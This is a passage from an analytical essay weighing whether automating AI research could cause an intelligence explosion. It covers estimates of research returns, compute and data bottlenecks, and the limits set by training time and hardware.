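The objection from diminishing returns is harder to answer, because they could set in early. Walsh observes that AI systems have usually made easy progress at first and then struggled. If every improvement is half the size of the one before, he argues, a machine could improve itself for ever without doubling its intelligence. The research may also get harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, an effect he called the "complexity brake".

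Yudkowsky calls an extreme version the "intelligence fizzle". If the return on research is only the natural logarithm of the effort put in, 1,000 units of effort yield a gain of 6.9. Adding that gain to the original effort raises the yield by less than 0.01, so the loop stops almost immediately.

He thinks human evolution counts against this. Between *Australopithecus* and modern humans the brain grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold, and the later part of that development took no longer than the earlier part. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little advantage, more efficient wiring should have led to smaller brains that used less energy, but brains grew. This is reasonable evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what lies beyond it, since natural selection and engineering face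 different difficulties. Some of the human advantage may also have come from language, which our species can't invent twice. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed all the important thresholds already.

In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later focused on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that the case for an intelligence explosion after that is too weak.

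Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in design ability was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that the comparison treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. He also points out that Turing's machines couldn't design anything. These criticisms succeed, and they leave the thesis with little direct support. They don't show that it is false, so Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt it.

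One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder, and points out that better fishermen don't change this. But progress won't necessarily slow down, because if the research returns r are above 1, each doubling of AI ability enlarges the AI workforce by more than the growing difficulty requires. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

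Thorstad's next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs only ten times faster. That rules out an unlimited speedup, but research at ten times its present speed would still be a large jump. Yudkowsky adds that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, can look for ways around an obstacle. Physical constraints will limit chips, whose transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, sooner than they limit intelligence as a whole.

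The fourth reason is that performance grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites research that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The objection depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Better software can also replace hardware. Yudkowsky reports that the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Thorstad invited defenders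 to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though it mostly covers software work. The objection still holds against any argument that infers an explosion from faster chips alone.

### How much evidence an explosion needs

Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and thinks such a claim should start with a low probability. Rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, which is still about five times as large as in 1900.

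He applies this standard to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I² (the case p = 2) and becomes infinite after 18 months.

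Bostrom supports his claim of falling recalcitrance with history, assuming that computing capacity doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that chip makers had to increase their effort about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up that pace. Bostrom also suggests that AI could improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress or by running on more hardware. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason for such gains to continue through many rounds. He says the possibility that we are one missing insight away from superintelligence only restates the original hope. His criticism of the 18-month curve seems right, but a large jump in intelligence doesn't require that curve or any other that reaches infinity.

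Whether an explosion is an extraordinary claim also depends on what it is compared with. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years in the industrial era, which makes another great acceleration look less strange. Yudkowsky distrusts all such comparisons, including those that favour his side, because everyone picks a different one. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Hanson chooses the farming and industrial revolutions, and one online sceptic chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky would rather work out what causes progress and how those causes change when AI does the research. He admits that his causal model gives only rough predictions, so it can't meet Thorstad's standard of evidence either.

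Some defenders make a weaker claim. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel point out that Good was mainly concerned with how an explosion begins, through a quick move from human-level AI to something well above it. A later defence, *Rebooting the Singularity*, requires only a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Thorstad distinguishes the hypothesis he criticises from weaker economic ones, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Millions of artificial researchers, none cleverer than a good human scientist, would fall far short of the singularity he argues against, but could still make discoveries faster than people could absorb them.

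## Whether each round of AI research makes the next one easier

Thorstad is right that good ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. An explosion is still possible if the research returns r are above 1.

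The value of r can be high even when new ideas are getting harder to find. Chip makers have had to keep expanding their research, yet Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure between 2006 and 2022 was about five. Both figures may be somewhat too high, but even a large error would be unlikely to bring them below 1.

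Researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research, because nobody can observe it in a fully automated loop yet. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, while the number of researchers doubles every twelve. In three years, efficiency doubles four times and research effort three times, so r is 4/3, or about 1.3. The method assumes that extra AI researchers will add to progress in the same way as extra people did.

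### Successive gains when r is 0.7 and when r is 1.3

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the next doubling of software takes 30 days. The doubling after that requires 2^(1/r) times as much research, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 0.7, the second doubling requires 2.7 times as much research and takes 35% longer. If r is 1.3, it requires only 1.7 times as much and takes 15% less time.

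The table follows both cases through successive 30-day months, with software starting at 1 and no duplicated research.

| Month | Gain in the month, r = 0.7 | Software at the end, r = 0.7 | Gain in the month, r = 1.3 | Software at the end, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2.0 | 2.0 | ×2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | ×1.7 | 3.4 | ×2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | ×1.5 | 5.3 | ×2.8 | 13 |
| 4 | ×1.4 | 7.6 | ×3.8 | 48 |
| 5 | ×1.4 | 10 | ×7.0 | 338 |
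| 6 | ×1.3 | 14 | ×37 | about 12,600 |

In the seventh month, the curve for r = 1.3 becomes infinite. In practice r would fall before then, as software approached some limit.

The weaker loop is also fast. With r at 0.7, software improves about 46-fold in twelve of these months. Forethought gives a similar example, a 30-fold gain in a little under a year, and compares it very roughly with the current annual improvement of the best AI systems from software and chips together. An r below 1 would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but the first year after automation could still be as eventful as any so far and involve far more capable systems.

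### What past software progress implies

Eth and Davidson first estimated how fast AI software improves. The compute needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality halved every 3.6 months, partly because chips became cheaper and profit margins thinner. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of AI software.

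To estimate r, Eth and Davidson used Epoch AI's comparisons of efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of practice that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They thought image recognition was the most relevant to leading AI systems, but its estimate ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency had risen 28% a year and the computing workforce about 7%, which gives an r of 4, but they put little trust in this figure.

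Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these data leave out. Gains from better training combine with gains from better fine-tuning, better scaffolding and running the finished model faster, which might raise r up to twofold. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore an r of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers' compute for experiments grew each year, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

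The answer depends on these adjustments. Lowering the range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 halves r. Halving the measured 1.4 for image recognition would give 0.7, and the loop would fizzle unless the unmeasured gains made up the difference. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely", which is about as much as their evidence supports.

Even an r that starts above 1 must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence. The distance to that limit determines how much progress an explosion could contain. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far AI software is from its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that software gains alone would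 compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year, and a chance of about 20% that they would compress more than ten. Their typical explosion therefore produces only a few years' worth of progress, but that could still leave governments and companies far behind.

Estimates of r based on language models are higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found a value of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, compared with 1.26 for image recognition. But companies were also buying far more compute in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress researchers would have made without the extra compute.

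### Why efficiency and capability both have to keep up

None of these estimates of r shows how much of the research AI can do. Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks that each need some work from people or AI, which puts two upper limits on output.

Tasks that only people can do are one limit on research output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then however efficient it becomes, output can't exceed 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what human researchers would produce alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, with 0 meaning not at all. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, research output can reach at most about six times the human level with half the tasks automated, and about 370 times with 90% automated.

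The other limit is the supply of labour. If the chips can do the work of 100 researchers and the company also employs 100 people, output can't exceed that of 200 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour across more of them. Efficiency gains add to that labour, much as population growth would.

Because neither kind of progress can replace the other, an explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

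- efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort
- capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

In the long run, the smaller ratio determines the pace. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, meaning that each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. The loop needs at least a doubling of efficiency to keep going.

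Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI has automated. Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He uses the time people took on METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45. The 60% estimate depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to every task longer than one hour would reduce the estimate to 30% and the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still enough for an explosion but leaves much less room for error.

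The 95% ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs to see what the ranges imply together.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability suffice, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37% |
| Only capability falls short | 7% |
| Both fall short | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence, which is weak and describes past AI development. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

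Better measurements of efficiency growth would resolve most of the uncertainty that data can resolve. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Measurements of efficiency disagree by a factor of more than ten. Adjusted for cheaper chips, the price of running open models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold per year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs and found that gains that didn't depend on using more compute came to only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the retraining data about 0.1. Tadepalli gives the price data half the weight and divides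 the rest equally between the retraining data and two older estimates. Shifting a little weight from the price data to the retraining data would bring his central figure below 1.

The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use in experiments. If Tadepalli counted it as a research input, effort would grow faster and efficiency returns would be about 0.8. However, the model never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker. Someone who expects AI to find research directions that people would miss has reason to think the model is too pessimistic.

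### Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as it works today, while people still do a large part of the research. They find that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if

research returns × research effort gained per point of AI ability × points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

where ability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and all growth is in logarithms. Software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so they set research returns at 1. Past models suggest that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by about 15%.

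The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would amount to only 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

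The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

These results differ mostly because they use different estimates of how much a better AI adds to research. Productivity surveys are one source for such estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method based on spending. They calculate that a one-point gain in ability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, multiplying that figure by the share of the budget spent on running AI gives the gain in research effort. AI companies don't publish this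 share. If it were 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop would be five to ten times too weak, which is Naam's range.

The table holds research returns at 1 and changes only AI's contribution to research. The twofold gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

| AI's contribution to research | Extra research effort when efficiency doubles | How much stronger the loop must become |
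|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice the workforce | 100% | already at the threshold |
| AI has raised productivity fourfold over 16 points | 48% | 1.8 times |
| AI has raised productivity twofold over 16 points | 22% | 3.6 times |
| Running AI takes 10% of the research budget | 7% to 15% | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought's r of 1.07 is compatible with Naam's estimate that the loop is currently five to ten times too weak. Forethought's figure is for the top row, where AI has already replaced the researchers, while Naam's is for a loop in which AI still contributes little.

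This is also the best reply to Naam, who asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. We can't tell from today's loop, because full automation would change the number that makes the loop weak. That number is already changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. Once AI does all the research, Naam's conclusion holds only if r itself is below 1.

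The result also depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold. With tenfold growth, research returns would be about 2.1, and a fourfold rise in productivity would be enough to put the loop slightly above the threshold.

Naam's argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on how much AI contributes now. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but the history of chips shows that r can be well above 1 even when ideas get harder to find.

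Adding more AI researchers may also make each one less productive. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because as companies add agents and compute, the work becomes more repetitive and more of it is wasted. In the equations, λ, the allowance for duplicated work, would then fall as the workforce grows. If so, an r measured when thousands of people did the research would be too high for millions of copies of the same model, whose ideas may be much more similar than those of the same number of people.

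A loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two algorithms each account for half the compute that a system needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that algorithm's compute to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. AI may be especially good at improving algorithms that researchers can test with little compute, so gains could be large at first and then shrink.

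The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from work that AI can test. According to Smith, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both, it helps to be persistent and to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. If he is right, AI could soon move from the bottom row of the table to the top. That would make research much faster, but whether progress kept accelerating would still depend on r.

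Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. Smith counters with METR's guess in November that AI accounts for about 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Such a speed-up shows that AI's contribution is growing, but it is weaker evidence about r, since automation can give research a one-time boost even if r is below 1.

AI companies could narrow these disagreements by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and how many of their technical advances come from AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

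## Whether computing power, data and training time limit the speed-up

Estimates of the research returns r mostly count researchers, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. To find out reliably whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it and compare the result with a model trained without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments, broadly defined to include all training that didn't directly shape a released model.

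Automation would make researchers plentiful long before it made chips plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The compute objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a thousand times as many researchers would be far less than a thousand times as productive if they had to share the same chips for their experiments.

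### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and a fixed amount of one input caps output, no matter how much the other grows.

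Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2, and K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^−0.2 approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. With these values, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress at most 32 times faster. The table shows how quickly Y approaches its ceiling for this and two other values of ρ.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Speed, ρ = −0.4 | Speed, ρ = −0.2 | Speed, ρ = 0 |
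|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

At 32 times today's speed, a year of progress would take about 11 days, but progress would then slow if ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues average past estimates for three fields of AI research and get a β of about 1, meaning that each time software doubles, the same research effort produces half the percentage growth. After five doublings, research running at the 32-fold ceiling would produce only today's growth rate. With a ceiling on research speed, the speed-up therefore fizzles out unless better software also makes the experiments themselves more productive.

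### What AI companies' spending implies

No one knows σ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what it would have to be for an intelligence explosion to occur, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed.

- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates as long as r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, r itself must be above 2.
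- If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They find the last condition fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion with no help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 would give each researcher ten times as much compute, while one with a σ near 0 would hardly change the amount.

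Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. But as the leading models grow, testing an idea at close to full size takes more compute. They therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

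The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Over the same period, wages fell as a share of research spending. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something are probably using it to replace labour if it is getting cheaper, but probably can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

Neither estimate of σ is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The other estimate of OpenAI's compute use that year, which assigns 90% to experiments, implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources probably draw the line between research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates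 of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and the second estimate is more sensitive to this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, which would be expensive but more informative.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

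Tom Davidson takes the objection seriously but thinks that economists' usual values of ρ exaggerate it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the range of those values as about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, so applying their results to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7, but it doesn't by itself show whether the true ceiling is higher or lower.

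Davidson has several reasons for thinking it is higher. Over long periods, businesses reorganise to make use of whatever they have plenty of, and ρ moves closer to 0. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. The studies also measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one, their median guess was six times. The survey is small and its answers are guesses, but it covers differences in ability, which Whitfill and Wu's data can't show because they treat all labour as equally good.

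Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system, and he can't believe that the resulting speed-up would be less than tenfold. Nobody has tested this, and he admits that a sceptic can simply disagree.

The most important dispute is over which input is scarce. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so both inputs grow together. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate points to an objection. If only experiments near the frontier are informative, better algorithms don't help, because they make the frontier model more capable by the same factor.

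Davidson replies that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of experiments that could be run at close to the largest scale has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. But companies were also hiring rapidly, and some of the measured improvement may have come from the growth in training runs.

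Davidson himself puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and expects compute to matter little in the early stages of an explosion. The table suggests it would matter sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, research is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which is actual compute multiplied by software efficiency, would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

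### Improvements that pay off only at larger scale

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, puts the chance of a gain of the same size at about 15%, and his main doubt concerns the compute used for training. Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. The clearest example is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16.

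Extending those lines to 10^23 calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Ho warns that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the progress that analysts have credited to new ideas came from these two older changes, whose benefit grew as companies trained larger models.

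That payoff would stop growing during a software explosion, because the number of chips is fixed. Estimates of r that credit the whole payoff to researchers would then be too high. Forethought acknowledges that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast had training compute stayed constant, r would be half as large, which could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

Davidson (2026) has since argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the correction is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their progress over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so efficiency has risen 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 calculations, the new algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient as the old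 ones. The 2.5-fold gain is the right figure for an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

Even this modest correction could stop the loop from sustaining itself. A 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters of a 3.3-fold gain in logarithms, so an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Davidson's argument also applies only to figures that companies calculate in this way, and companies don't publish those figures. The problem still applies in full to comparisons across many years, like the one between LSTMs and Transformers.

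Ho thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold assumed in many older estimates of r. This makes an explosion more likely, but scale-dependence makes it less likely, and he ends up more sceptical than before without ruling it out. New algorithms might work well without more compute. According to another Epoch AI study, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited hardware, found algorithms that gave frontier performance without frontier levels of compute.

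### Whether training data runs out

Ho's other explanation for fast software progress is better data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested it by training small models from scratch with every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections, one design and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. In their results, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, newer data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent.

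These models were tiny, each trained with at most 10^19 calculations, and were scored on fairly easy tests. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm, so careful selection of training text may matter less for frontier models. Many advances in model design were also valuable because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured by comparing small runs.

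Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and researchers can't keep making better selections from a fixed archive for ever. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. But Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the gains came from better filtering and from synthetic data (text written by AI). Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other subject, and AI could try out variations in the same way. If so, improving data would be one of the easier parts of the loop to automate, and it may depend less on larger training runs.

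There is no sign yet that progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is slowing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. However, OpenAI measured this on its own code, so it may be weak evidence of progress on other kinds of text.

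Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines further data problems that AI will face once it overtakes people. Developers now improve their data by drawing on human skill, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce compute. AI could also understand its own inventions less well than older designs, because current models learn poorly from a handful of examples. It knows the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but no such material will exist for a successor it invents.

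Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It argues that they slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step would have taken less time than the one before, that remains true even if every step takes 50% longer.

That depends heavily on the extra work of producing data staying constant. In Chan and colleagues' central case, which ignores compute and data limits, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. If the extra work grew by a third with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. Forethought's best evidence that it won't grow that fast is that data in many areas has been approaching the level of top experts, with no clear slowdown. Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could delay the automation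 of AI research. Examples of good judgement about which experiment to run are much scarcer than examples of good code.

### The months a training run takes

Chan and colleagues report that a leading training run can take three months or more, and call it the most significant process that AI can't simply speed up. At three months per run, a company can train only four successive generations in a year. These might still differ a great deal, since thousands of fast researchers could prepare many improvements during each run. But Ord showed that a minimum time per generation would prevent a mathematical singularity.

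The main way around the delay of training a new model from scratch is to keep the existing one and repeatedly train it further on particular skills, which takes much less time. Nobody knows how far this can go before the underlying model becomes the limit. Software gains can also shorten training runs, but a company can't then use the same gains to make its models more capable. Retraining time is therefore a weaker objection than the compute bottleneck, since adding researchers doesn't produce more chips.

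### From software to chips and factories

If fixed compute stops the software loop, the remedy is more compute, which AI could help supply. If AI designed better chips as well as better software, the result would be what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion. In a full-stack explosion, AI would also take over chip production, including the factories and the machines and materials they need.

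More compute raises the maximum speed that the production function allows. With ρ at −0.2, doubling the compute for experiments raises that maximum from 32 to 64 times today's speed. Chip research has also had high returns in the past, with an r of about five to seven. The wider loops may therefore sustain an explosion better than the software loop, even though each round takes longer.

Hardware improves more slowly than software because it requires physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. AI already helps to design chips, but a factory still has to make them, and a new factory needs buildings, equipment and electricity. Robots could speed up some of this work. An intelligence explosion that depended on better hardware would probably take years, and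 people would be able to see the construction happening.

A milder version of the wider loop already exists, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In their model, the strengths of the different loops add up. If the software loop had 70% of the strength it needed to sustain itself, and the loops through spending on compute and data supplied another 40%, AI progress would accelerate, even though neither contribution would be enough alone. A software loop that fell short on its own would then only delay an explosion, provided that investors kept paying and chip makers could keep up with demand.

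Physics sets the final limits on computing. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a message needs at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres long. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature gives off at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, which limits how much ordinary computing a given supply of energy can support. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far AI can progress before it reaches such limits.

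Rapid growth could reach even a distant limit quickly. If software could still become a million times more efficient, that would take only about 20 doublings, or less than two years at one doubling a month. Energy could also run short. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity and its consumption doubled every seven months, it would need the entire supply in just under four years, unless chips became more efficient or people built many more power stations.

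## Signs of acceleration so far and the forecasts based on them

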